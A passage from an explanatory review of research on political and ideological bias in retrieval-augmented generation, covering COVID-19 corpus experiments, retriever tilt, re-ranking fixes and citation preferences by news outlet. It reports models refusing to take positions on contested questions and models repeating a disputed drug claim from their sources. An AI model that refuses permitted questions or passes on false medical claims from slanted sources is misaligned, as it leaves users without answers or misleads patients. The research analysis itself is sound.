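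The analysis produced five factors. Salari and colleagues used the three whose ends matched one of the two groups of articles most clearly. The word pairs in the table come from their follow-up study, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*

| Dimension | Expert's label | Group | Word pairs with high loadings |
|---|---|---|---|
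| 1(+) | Disputed treatments | Controversial | mechanical + ventilation, discharged + patients |
| 1(−) | Broad focus (effects on mental health) | Endorsed | social + media, anxiety + symptoms |
| 2(+) | Research ethics | Endorsed | translation + omissions, reliability + warrant |
| 2(−) | Comparative treatment analysis | Controversial | hydroxychloroquine + azithromycin, randomized + trial |
| 3(+) | Statistical rigour | Controversial | interval + prolongation, hydroxychloroquine + alone |
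| 3(−) | Dissemination of science | Endorsed | online + supplementary, ethics + declarations |

The label "statistical rigour" is partly ironic, because its full description refers to seemingly rigorous statistics that give the impression that hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin reduce deaths.

The two ends of a dimension are sets of words that rarely occur in the same article. Salari and colleagues point out that they need not be opposing ideologies. For example, Dimension 1 has words about hospital patients at one end and words about anxiety and online classes at the other, which is mainly a difference of subject.

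The "research ethics" end of the dimension may reflect a publisher's legal disclaimer rather than a discourse in the articles themselves. Seven of its word pairs have exactly the same loading, which would make sense if they nearly always occurred together. All seven also fit a standard disclaimer that one medical publisher attaches to supplementary files. The disclaimer declines to warrant the reliability of translations and rejects responsibility for omissions "arising from translation and adaptation". The "dissemination of science" end also seems to consist of stock phrases from journal pages. One of the pairs at the 2(−) end, "protein" with "creative", is probably a garbled version of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation.

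Berber Sardinha and Fitzsimmons-Doolan warn against interpreting word lists on their own, and the expert did read the articles. But the two researchers also call the labelling inherently subjective and recommend doing it in teams. They advise using at least five texts per variable, or 5,000 articles for 1,000 word pairs, and their own case study had 5,109 posts for 1,000 words. With only about 1,100 articles, another sample might not produce the same dimensions.

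### The experiment

Salari and colleagues selected the five most extreme-scoring articles at each end of each dimension, 30 in all, and wrote six questions for each end. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, all of which were old by late 2026. Each model answered every question five times with retrieved passages and five times without.

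For each question, the retriever first discarded every article that didn't belong to the intended end of the dimension, then picked the three passages most similar to the question from the remaining articles. When the question was whether hydroxychloroquine works, the model therefore received passages from articles promoting such treatments and none from the endorsed group.

There were two prompts, regular and enhanced. The regular prompt contained the question and the passages, and instructed the model to use only those passages. The enhanced prompt instructed the model to answer according to "a particular ideology", and added the expert's label and description of that end of the dimension, along with its typical vocabulary. It also allowed the model to use its own knowledge as well as the passages. In the versions without passages, both prompts instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge.

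To score the answers, the researchers joined together all of a model's answers for one end of a dimension and compared the result with reference articles from the same end. They turned each text into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

> similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1.

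The researchers made two versions of the score. The semantic version uses embeddings, which are numbers that a small language model computes to represent what a text is about, and the lexical version uses weighted word counts. The table gives the semantic scores, averaged over the four models.

| Dimension | Regular prompt, no documents | Regular prompt, documents | Enhanced prompt, no documents | Enhanced prompt, documents |
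|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1(+) Disputed treatments | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 1(−) Broad focus | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 2(+) Research ethics | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 2(−) Comparative treatment analysis | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 3(+) Statistical rigour | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 3(−) Dissemination of science | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

With the regular prompt, the documents raised the average score at five of the six ends. The exception was "research ethics", where the questions are about how countries and hospitals handled the pandemic, which gives a model no reason to repeat a publisher's disclaimer. The lexical scores followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.66 to 0.72 on disputed treatments and staying at 0.87 on research ethics.

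Salari and colleagues conclude that models align with the ideology of the texts they retrieve, and that the enhanced prompt strengthens the effect. Documents added about 0.10 on average with the enhanced prompt, compared with 0.05 without it. But most of that increase came from the answers without documents, whose average fell by 0.04 under the enhanced prompt, while the average with documents rose by only 0.01.

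The paper is inconsistent about which of these differences are statistically significant. According to the text, the regular prompt produced a significant difference in lexical similarity but not in semantic similarity. The results table marks only the difference in semantic similarity as significant. Yet both p-values in that table, 0.00023 for semantic similarity and 0.043 for lexical similarity, are below the paper's threshold of 0.05. This inconsistency doesn't affect the averages, and small p-values wouldn't resolve the more serious doubt about what the scores measure.

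### Copying the words or adopting the view

The regular prompt instructs the model to answer only from the retrieved passages. The researchers then compare its answers with articles from the same end of the dimension, which appear to be the articles the passages came from. A model that follows its instructions will reuse the articles' terms, so its score will rise whether or not the articles have an ideology.

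The experiment had no documents without the ideology in question, so it could not separate ideology from ordinary copying. The articles about the pandemic's effects on mental health are a rough substitute. They raised the semantic score by 0.10, while articles promoting disputed treatments raised it by 0.07. If the mental health articles counted as ideological because their field has its own discourse, so would every other document, and the finding would be that models write like the documents they are told to use.

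Similarity scores are also poor at distinguishing agreement from disagreement. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two nearly identical sentences about grant funding whose embeddings had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one sentence was negated. Salari and colleagues used a different embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. *BaIT* (2022), a system for checking headlines against articles, also uses that model, but only to find the relevant sentences. It then uses a second set of embeddings, from a model trained to detect contradiction, to work out whether they agree. This design assumes that sentences can contradict each other even when their all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings are similar.

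Word counts have a related problem. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) found that opinions for and against the same thing often have very similar wording, since both sides need the same nouns. Salari and colleagues used TF-IDF weighting, which normally reduces this problem by giving less weight to words that occur in many documents. But they calculated the weights from only two texts at a time, the answers and the reference articles, so every word the two share gets the same adjustment for rarity. "Hydroxychloroquine" is adjusted no differently from "patients", or from "the" if they left such words in. This may be why the lexical score for research ethics was already 0.87 before the models had seen any documents.

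An example in the paper's appendix shows the problem most clearly. Without any documents, Gemini responded to the regular prompt that hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin are not an effective treatment, and cited clinical trials and the World Health Organization. With the enhanced prompt, again without documents, it wrote that the combination "has shown promise" and can be an effective option. Gemini had switched to the position of the articles on disputed treatments, yet its semantic similarity to those articles, over all its answers for that end of the dimension, fell from 0.81 to 0.75.

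The score covers six questions, so the other answers may have lowered it. Some of those questions, such as who is most at risk of dying, give a model little opportunity to express a view on hydroxychloroquine. Even so, a measure of ideology should not fall when a model starts endorsing the disputed drug on request. The score probably fell partly because the first answer discussed trials, deaths, ventilation and side effects in some detail, as the articles do, while the second was much shorter.

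The example also shows how much the enhanced prompt can do on its own. It names an ideology and tells the model to reflect it, much like the role prompts in earlier studies. A model that complies is following an instruction, so the result gives developers who never write such an instruction little reason to worry. The regular prompt is closer to ordinary use, since many companies tell a chatbot to answer only from their documents.

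A model given only pro-hydroxychloroquine articles and told to use nothing else will still quite likely tell people that the drug works, which would endanger patients. But whether a drug reduces deaths is a factual question, even if opinions about this one divided along political lines, and a model that repeats a false claim from its sources has not necessarily adopted their ideology. The published scores can't show whether the models adopted the ideology or only repeated the claim, or even how often they endorsed the drug.

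### Temperature and instructions to stay neutral

The follow-up study, from July 2026, repeated the experiment with the same four models at five temperatures, from 0.1 (least random) to 0.9 (most random). At every temperature, answers with documents were on average closer to the reference articles than answers without them. Salari and colleagues report that similarity was lowest at 0.1 and highest at moderate temperatures, and that temperature had a statistically significant effect.

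The effect of temperature was also tiny. With the enhanced prompt and documents, the semantic score averaged 0.826 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.835 at 0.5, and the other three averages fell in between. Adjusting the temperature would do almost nothing to keep a corpus from influencing the answers.

One larger change looks like an error in the data. With the regular prompt and no documents, Qwen's semantic score on disputed treatments was 0.80 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.90 at 0.3, and 0.82 at 0.5. Its score with documents at 0.3 was also 0.90. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini show the same jump, to almost exactly their scores with documents, but Gemini doesn't. Answers written with documents may have been put in the wrong column for the three models that show the jump, which is a simpler explanation than the follow-up's suggestion that a little randomness may temporarily improve alignment.

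Answers with documents were also longer. With the enhanced prompt, they averaged about 260 to 270 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 150 without documents. Longer answers can include more of what the articles mention, so length alone may explain some of the increase in similarity.

Salari and colleagues also tried to suppress the effect, using only GPT-4o mini. They gave it the same passages, label, description and vocabulary as the enhanced prompt, but told it to stay strictly neutral and not to reflect any of the ideological information. Similarity fell, most in the lexical score and least in the semantic one, as would be expected if the model simply avoided the listed words. It may also have become more neutral about the treatments, but nobody checked what the answers recommended. The follow-up acknowledges that similarity measures may be insufficient and that human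 evaluation may be needed.

Qwen's answers were the most similar to the reference articles, and GPT-4o mini's had the lowest semantic similarity scores. The researchers suggest that documents influence larger models less because those models have more knowledge of their own. That is plausible, but Qwen could also have scored highest by copying more of the passages into its answers.

### A better test

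A fairer experiment would ask the same question each time and change only the documents. For example, researchers could ask whether hydroxychloroquine helps against COVID-19 and give the model no documents, articles promoting the drug, articles finding no benefit, or articles about its use for malaria. The malaria articles use many of the same words but take no position on COVID-19, so they would show how much of any effect comes from copied words. The articles should be of similar length, and the prompt should not mention an ideology. Running the experiment with and without the instruction to use only the documents would show how much that instruction matters.

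The existing questions almost allow such a comparison. "How do doctors assess severe illness risk?" appears at both ends of Dimension 3, so the models answered it once with controversial articles and once with endorsed ones. But the questions about hydroxychloroquine, for which a comparison would have been most useful, appear only at the controversial ends.

People who don't know which documents the model received could then label each answer as endorsing the drug, rejecting it or leaving the matter open. If endorsements became common only when the model received the articles promoting the drug, the documents must have changed its position. Researchers could also trace individual facts from each source into the answer. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this for news articles.

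Similarity scores could still help detect a discourse that involves no clear stance, but the researchers would have to use reference articles the model hadn't seen. They would also need to subtract the answer's similarity to articles from the opposing group. If an answer scored 0.84 against unseen articles promoting the drug and 0.83 against unseen articles rejecting it, they would learn almost nothing from it, although 0.84 looks high on its own.

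Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment has several of these features. They took 107 controversial issues and human-written arguments for both sides from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They worded each question in six neutral ways, because loaded wording could itself sway the answer, and asked the models to choose between two positions. Each model answered without any arguments, with arguments for one side only, and with different mixtures of arguments for both sides.

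The arguments changed the models' stances on many issues. Grok 3 scored highest on openness to arguments, 39% above the median model. The researchers recorded which position each model chose, so copied vocabulary can't explain these changes. This is stronger evidence than the COVID-19 studies provide that source texts influence a model's position, although the test has no retriever and its forced choice can't detect framing.

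The arguments did not always sway the models. In 39% of the combinations of model and issue, the model already chose the same side at least 95% of the time without any arguments, and on some issues even one-sided arguments did not change its choice. Occasionally they had the opposite effect. When Llama 3.1 8B received only arguments against a ban on TikTok, its support for the ban rose by 12%. The arguments also affected whether a model would answer. Without them, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83% of the time. It refused far less often on contentious issues when the prompt contained arguments, even evenly balanced ones.

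## Does the search step favour one political side?

Triedman and Shmatikov chose the arguments their models received. In a working RAG system, the retriever selects the documents the model receives, and most users never see the ones it left out. If the retriever tends to select documents from one political side, the answers may lean that way even when the model itself does not.

### How a retriever ranks documents

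An embedding-based retriever ranks passages by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the question's. It puts the highest-ranked passages, often between one and ten, into the prompt.

This cut-off can turn a slight preference into a large one. Suppose the best passage in favour of a higher minimum wage always has a similarity of 0.81 to the question, and the best passage against it 0.80. A retriever that supplies only one passage will supply the one in favour every time.

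A political tilt in the search results can come from the corpus, the retriever or the question. The corpus may contain more documents from one side. The retriever's embedding model may place one side's documents closer to neutral questions, perhaps because that side's vocabulary is more common in its training text. A question worded in partisan language may also be closer to documents that use the same language.

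Retrievers also have biases unrelated to politics. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes biases towards documents that are short, mention the subject early or repeat the question's wording. Such documents can outrank ones that contain the evidence. If one side mostly published short leaflets and the other long reports, a bias towards short documents would favour the first side.

### One score for every part of the system

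Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured the tilt of each part on the same scale:

> bias = (texts with a conservative view − texts with a liberal view) / all texts

The score runs from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative). A text that contains both views, or neither, adds nothing to either side.

The test used 200 pairs of opposing statements from the collection that Fulay and colleagues had used on reward models. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a question that either statement could answer. One pair was about whether a higher minimum wage improves living standards for low-income workers or eliminates jobs and hurts small businesses. Each model chose between the two statements twice, once without a document and once with the document that the retriever ranked highest. The retriever was GTE-base, a small embedding model with 109 million parameters, and it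 searched a corpus of political texts from social media, news articles and congressional newsletters.

Kim and colleagues describe the result with a linear model:

> R_b = s × E_b + L_b + ε

- R_b is the bias of the whole system's answers.
- E_b is the bias of the documents the retriever ranks highest.
- L_b is the bias of the language model's answers without documents.
- s is the sensitivity, meaning how far the system's score moves when the retriever's score moves by one point.
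- ε covers everything else, such as the quality and relevance of the documents.

The original retriever scored −0.43. The table shows the scores of the six language models and the retriever score at which each system would reach zero. The last column is a rough estimate of s, calculated from the slope between those two points. It is not the researchers' fitted value.

| Model | Alone (L_b) | With documents (R_b) | Retriever score needed for R_b = 0 | Approximate s |
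|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

Without ε, the predicted system score for Llama 8B is far too low. The model alone scored −0.85 and the retriever −0.43, so any positive s would predict a system score below −0.85. With s at 0.60, the prediction would be −1.11, which is off the scale. The actual score was −0.50, so ε must be about 0.61. That is too large to treat as noise, and it cancels most of the model's own lean.

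A likely reason is that a document partly replaces the model's own preference instead of adding to it. A weighted average, s × E_b + (1 − s) × L_b, would describe this more naturally. The paper doesn't use this formula, but with the rough values of s, the formula comes within 0.1 of the observed score for all six models. The prompt probably also contributed, because the version with a document included an instruction to choose "based on the CONTEXT".

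The linear model is still useful for predicting what happens when only the retriever changes. Kim and colleagues found a straight-line relationship for every model they tested, and similar patterns with a second retriever and a different corpus. The linear model is much less useful for predicting a system's political leaning from separate tests of its parts.

### How much of the tilt comes from the retriever

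E_b measures what the retriever returns. A neutral retriever would return mostly liberal documents if the corpus had more of them, or more that were relevant to the questions, so the score of −0.43 doesn't show that GTE-base is biased towards liberal documents.

Most of the −0.43 probably reflects the documents available to the retriever, GTE-base, because later work found scores closer to zero with a balanced collection. *ReFaRAG* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues) reports a score of −0.17 for GTE-base on a collection with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) reports −0.12 with a new set of questions. Each score comes from 200 questions, and a retriever with no preference would score between −0.14 and 0.14 about 95% of the time, so GTE-base may still lean slightly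 to the left.

Kim and colleagues also built a corpus of 2,564 documents, half liberal and half conservative, and then varied the proportions. With Llama 405B and the original retriever, the system's score changed linearly with the proportions. An organisation that wants to know how its chatbot will lean can therefore start by checking its own documents.

### Tilting the retriever the other way

Kim and colleagues tried to remove the system's political lean by retraining the retriever. They used contrastive training, which in this case moved a question's embedding closer to conservative documents and further from liberal ones. They produced 60 versions of the retriever for the political task and tested 20 with scores spread across the range.

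One question was about the role government should play in the move to renewable energy. The original retriever found a passage calling for government purchases of clean energy, and Llama 8B chose the answer in favour of government investment. A retrained retriever found a Republican text about free markets, and Llama 8B switched to the free-market answer. Gemma 9B, which is less sensitive to documents, stayed with government investment.

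For five of the six models, the retriever that brought the system to zero was conservative. With a neutral retriever, Llama 8B would still score about −0.24 because some of its own lean remains, so the documents have to lean right to offset it. Gemma 27B is the exception, but its answers hardly responded to the documents, so its value of −0.22 in the table means little.

Retraining made the retriever somewhat worse at ordinary searches. On standard search tasks, the original scored 0.526 on a measure of how relevant the top result is, where 1 is perfect. The version that balanced Llama 8B scored 0.481, a loss of about 9%, and the version that balanced Llama 405B scored 0.513. Kim and colleagues call the losses minimal, but the larger loss might be too much for a company whose chatbot mainly answers questions about products or medicine.

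Two methods that take less compute did worse. Shifting each question's embedding towards that of the word "republican" reduced the search score to 0.422 for Llama 8B and 0.369 for Mistral. Picking at random among the top three or eight documents barely changed the tilt, since most of those documents were liberal too.

A score of zero can mean that opposite leans on different issues cancel out, as with questionnaire averages. The right amount of tilt also depends on the language model, so a developer who switched from Llama 8B to Llama 405B would need a different retriever.

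### Politically worded questions

The questions in these tests were meant to be neutral, but people often reveal their politics in their questions. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested whether left-wing and right-wing wording brings up different articles. Their corpus came from AllSides, a website that groups news coverage of the same story and labels its political leaning. They kept only stories with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, about 17,000 articles in total, so the corpus wouldn't favour either side.

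GPT-5 mini wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning question about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, on the economics of a $10.10 minimum wage, the left-leaning question was about the benefits for low-income workers "despite some job losses", and the right-leaning question was about the harm to employment and small businesses.

The researchers ran the questions through five embedding-based retrievers and BM25, an older method that matches words. For each question's top ten articles, they subtracted the share of left-leaning articles from the share of right-leaning ones. They then subtracted the left-leaning question's result from the right-leaning question's, which gives a gap between −2 and 2. A positive gap means the questions brought up articles from their own side.

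All six retrievers had a small but statistically significant positive gap, from 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in a list of ten changes the result by 0.2. The largest gap, for OpenAI's retriever, therefore amounts to one such replacement in every four or five pairs of lists, and the smallest to one in every nine.

Tang and colleagues also used real questions from two Reddit forums, AskALiberal and AskConservatives. Two language models judged each writer's politics from the body of the post, and the researchers kept the 2,552 questions on which both models agreed. Among articles that two LLM judges considered relevant, the gap was larger, from 0.069 to 0.195. But only 40% of the lists contained any relevant articles, and those typically had two, so a single article could change the result a lot. Over all ten articles, the gap was at most about 0.06.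 Liberals and conservatives on Reddit also ask about different subjects, whereas the paired questions kept the subject the same.

Tang and colleagues argue that the retrievers respond to the asker's politics as well as to partisan vocabulary. They scored how partisan each question's words were and removed the part of the gap that this score could explain. In the paired test, most of the gap remained, but this was also true for BM25 (0.038 of the original 0.043), which can only match words. The vocabulary score must therefore miss some of the effect of wording, and may miss it for the other retrievers too. Linear probes distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning questions with about 85% accuracy from the embeddings, but this doesn't show that the information affects the ranking.

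A RAG system could return people's own opinions to them with sources attached. Someone who asks about the costs of a higher minimum wage gets slightly more right-leaning articles, and if the model bases its answer on them, the answer could look like independent confirmation of the asker's view. The study didn't have a model write answers, so the effect on answers is an inference. The effect on the articles is also much smaller than the effect Törnberg and Schimmel found when they told the model the asker's politics.

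Some of the gap is also what a good search engine should produce. A question about costs to small businesses calls for articles on those costs, and right-leaning outlets may cover them more. A system could also search with a neutral version of the question, which would bring up articles the user hadn't thought to ask for. But rewriting the question doesn't change how the retriever encodes the documents, which *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate source of bias from the match between question and document.

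### Re-ranking instead of retraining

A developer can also leave the retriever alone and change which of its results reach the model. ReFaRAG keeps liberal and conservative documents in separate collections and finds the best match in each. It then picks the conservative document with a chosen probability m, and the liberal one otherwise, so that on average:

> E_b = 2m − 1

Setting m to 0.7 gives a score of 0.4, roughly what Llama 8B needed in the retraining experiment. The developer can set m exactly and change it for a different model, while the tilt from retraining is hard to predict.

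The 2026 method extends this to several documents. Zhao and colleagues first estimated how strongly a document at each position in the prompt affects the answers of four small models. Then, for each question, they took the 20 most similar documents and chose which to use, and in what order, to maximise total similarity while keeping the predicted bias over all the questions between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the results with three documents per question. A similarity of 1 means that the method kept the three closest documents, and 0 means that it used the three least similar of the 20.

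| Model | Bias with ordinary retrieval | Bias after re-ranking | Similarity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0.995 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.36 | 0.04 | 0.910 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.18 | −0.14 | 1.000 |

The method worked for three of the models. For Gemma, the formula wrongly predicted that the closest documents would keep the bias within the limit, so the method did not replace them. The similarity figures come from the retriever itself and don't show whether the chosen documents were as useful or accurate as the ones they replaced.

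Refusals complicate the comparison because they count as zero. In the ReFaRAG tests, Gemma without documents had a nearly neutral score of −0.145 because it failed to choose an answer 85.5% of the time. Every answer it did give must have been liberal. With a document, it failed to choose only 8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the document as a sign of the user's opinion, or that documents weaken the effect of its training to avoid sensitive questions.

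Re-ranking takes less computation than retraining and doesn't harm other searches, so it looks like the better choice where it is possible. But it requires someone to label the documents first. The statements in these experiments already had liberal or conservative labels, which a company's files and the open web lack. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort political documents into left, centre and right, it agreed with human readers 60% of the time, and the readers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. A method with only two collections also can't classify a document that might belong to neither side, such as a table of employment figures.

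*PRISM: A Framework for Producing Interpretable Political Bias Embeddings* (2025), which is unrelated to the essay test of the same name, represents each article's political bias as an embedding rather than forcing it into one of two groups. A search can then favour articles that differ politically from one another, though the results may be somewhat less relevant. This variety alone doesn't correct for a model's own political lean.

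### Balance when the evidence is uneven

The target score in all these methods is zero, which makes sense only for some questions. Zhao and colleagues wrote their questions so that neither answer was uniquely correct, and they state that equal balance follows from this design and is not a general requirement.

Giving each side equal space can make the system less accurate when one answer is better supported. In the COVID-19 corpus that Salari and colleagues used, about one in ten articles promoted unapproved treatments. A re-ranker that gave each side half the places would make those treatments look far better supported than they were. Correcting for the model's own lean could also reduce accuracy. If a model favours the liberal answer on a climate question because the evidence supports it, a retriever tilted to the right would push the model towards the worse answer.

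Matching the proportions in the corpus isn't a reliable solution either, because the number of documents supporting a view is a poor measure of the evidence for it. A hundred websites can repeat one press release, and a single large trial can outweigh dozens of small ones.

A retriever could treat the facts and values in a political question differently. On the minimum wage, it could choose studies of job losses by their quality, whichever side they help, and look for a range of views on what employers owe their workers. That would require judging the quality of evidence, which cosine similarity and liberal or conservative labels don't measure.

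## Given sources from both sides, which ones shape the answer?

An answer can be unbalanced even when the retriever returns equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The model condenses the articles into a paragraph or two, so it leaves out most of what they contain and may cite only some of them. To study this step on its own, researchers skip the retriever and give every model the same documents. They then record which articles each model cites, which facts it repeats or which position it takes.

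### Which article gets the citation

*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied citations using news stories from AllSides, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about each event. All the articles date from 2024, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o wrote one question about each event that both articles could answer, for a total of 1,340. When people compared the two articles for 50 of the questions, they found them equally relevant 94% of the time.

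Five models answered the questions, with the articles in both orders, and the prompt told them to cite exactly one article per answer. The researchers summarised the results in a Citation Preference Index (CPI):

> CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100

The index runs from −100 (only right-leaning articles cited) to 100 (only left-leaning ones). The five scores ranged from 4.97 for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.64 for Qwen2.5 14B, all significantly above zero. Six retrievers that ranked the same articles scored between −2.8 and 1.6.

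The paper describes a score of 10.64 as meaning that the model is 10.64% more likely to cite a left-leaning source than a right-leaning one, which understates the difference. Out of 100 citations, a score of 10.64 means about 55.3 to left-leaning sources and 44.7 to right-leaning ones, so the model cited left-leaning sources about 24% more often (55.3 / 44.7 = 1.24). The lowest score, 4.97, means about 52.5 citations to 47.5, or about 10% more often.

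The instruction to cite only one article probably makes the lean look larger than it is in ordinary use, because a model that is free to cite both will often do so. The choice of article also doesn't always change what the reader learns. In one of the paper's examples, CNN Business and Fox Business both report that the US economy added 216,000 jobs in December. GPT-4o cited CNN and GPT-4o mini cited Fox, but their answers were almost the same.

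### The effect of the outlet's name

In the main test, each article came with its outlet's name. Dai and colleagues repeated the test without the names, and again with the names swapped, so that the left-leaning article appeared under the right-leaning outlet's name and vice versa. The table shows the CPI in each case. The CPI always counts an article on its original side, whatever name it carries.

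| Model | Original names | No names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 |

After the swap, four of the five models cited the right-leaning articles more often, because those articles now carried the names of left-leaning outlets. Dai and colleagues conclude that the outlet affects which articles the models cite more than the text does.

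A rough calculation supports them for every model except GPT-4o. The score is the effect of the text plus the effect of the names, and swapping the names reverses the sign of the second effect. Half the difference between the original and swapped scores is therefore the effect of the names. For Llama, this is (6.69 + 4.72) / 2, or about 5.7 of its 6.69 points. For GPT-4o, it is about 3.2 of 9.15, so most of its lean came from the articles themselves. The cause might be the articles' politics, or the left-leaning articles might have answered the questions slightly better in ways that a check of 50 pairs would miss.

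The wording of the question had a larger effect than the names. Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4o write questions from only the left-leaning article or only the right-leaning one. Llama scored 21.59 on the left-leaning questions and −17.86 on the right-leaning ones. Some of that gap is reasonable, since a question based on one article may ask about something the other barely covers. The preference for left-leaning names was also much less consistent on the right-leaning questions. Removing the names made no difference to GPT-4o mini but made Llama cite right-leaning articles slightly less often.

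Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found an effect of outlet names in a different task. They gave twelve models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 events, also from AllSides, and asked which one they would publish on the basis of journalistic standards. Most models picked right-leaning articles least often. Showing the outlets' names strengthened this preference. When the names were swapped, models chose right-leaning articles more often if they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models had weaker preferences, which fits Dai and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 14B leaned further left than their smaller versions.

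### Politics or credibility

Models may favour left-leaning outlets for reasons other than politics. They may prefer outlets that their training text describes as reliable, and in the AllSides collection those may more often be left-leaning. Khan and colleagues asked about journalistic standards in their prompt, so it was reasonable for the models to consider an outlet's reputation.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested source preferences without political content. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or product, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Most models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. All 13 favored newspapers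 with a higher circulation. Repeating the less favored source's version could reverse the preference.

The effect of a source label can also depend on the subject. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, models agreed less with texts about public health and COVID-19 when the researchers attributed them to Chinese sources. They also agreed less with texts about how healthcare systems are organised when the researchers attributed them to American sources. The models may treat a country's sources as more credible on some subjects than on others, since a general bias against one country wouldn't explain both results.

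Dai and colleagues show that models know the outlets' politics. GPT-4o classified outlets as left-leaning or right-leaning with 99.8% accuracy from their names, but with only 64% accuracy from the text of an article, where guessing would give 50%. The gap is less striking because the correct answers were AllSides' ratings of the outlets, so an article like the Fox report on job numbers counts as right-leaning even if nothing in it leans right. A model that knows an outlet's politics may also still choose it for other reasons. To separate politics from credibility, researchers would need to compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar circulations and records of accuracy, which neither of the studies with real outlets did.

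Telling the models to be fair didn't help. Dai and colleagues told them in one test to keep the answer and citations unbiased, and in another to analyse the political bias of each document before answering. In nearly all cases, the models cited left-leaning articles even more often. Khan and colleagues' instruction to ignore preconceptions about news sources also had little effect and sometimes backfired. If a model associates certain outlets with unbiased reporting, a request for unbiased sources may lead it to choose those outlets more often. Hiding source names reduces the lean but also removes a useful clue about which sources are reliable.

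### Which facts reach the answer

A citation doesn't show which parts of an article the model used. Lai and colleagues therefore traced individual facts. Their benchmark, PoliFrameQA, has 1,907 questions, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article from AllSides, 5,721 articles in all. GPT-4o mini answered each question three times, using one article each time. Software then split these reference answers into about 71,400 short statements that someone could check individually. There are three kinds:

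- Shared facts (about 47,000) appear in the reference answers for at least two leanings.
- Neutral stance-specific facts (about 19,200) appear in only one, but wouldn't sway a reader.
- Informationally biased facts (about 5,200) also appear in only one, and their selection or emphasis could sway a reader.

Informational bias can consist entirely of true statements. Suppose three articles report that a governor has signed a law raising the minimum wage to $15. Only the right-leaning article adds that a trade union is the governor's largest donor, and only the left-leaning one adds that the law's main opponent owns a private jet. Both details may be true, but neither concerns the law's effects, and each encourages the reader to distrust one side.

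Lai and colleagues gave each model all three articles at once and calculated three scores from its answer:

> Coverage = neutral facts repeated / all neutral facts in the reference answers
>
> BiasRatio = biased facts repeated / all facts in the model's answer
>
> selective bias for one side = that side's biased facts repeated / all of that side's biased facts

Coverage counts each shared fact once, as neutral. In an invented example, the reference answers contain 10 neutral facts and 5 biased ones: 2 from the left-leaning article, 1 from the centrist one and 2 from the right-leaning one. A model's answer contains 5 of the neutral facts and 3 biased ones, 1 from the left and 2 from the right. Its Coverage is 0.5, because it includes 5 of the 10 neutral facts, and its BiasRatio is about 0.38, because 3 of its 8 facts are biased. Its selective bias, the share of each article's biased facts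 that it includes, is 1/2 for the left, 0/1 for the centre and 2/2 for the right.

The labels are less certain than the formulas. Five people judged each of 594 facts, and software that imitated their votes labelled the rest. The software's agreement with the majority was moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but higher than one person's agreement with the other four (0.35). The facts that most clearly counted as biased were often opinions, such as "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy". The software's instructions also describe names, numbers and other specific details as usually neutral, so it might have labelled the governor's donor as neutral, even though the definition covers true but slanted details.

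### Is one side's bias amplified?

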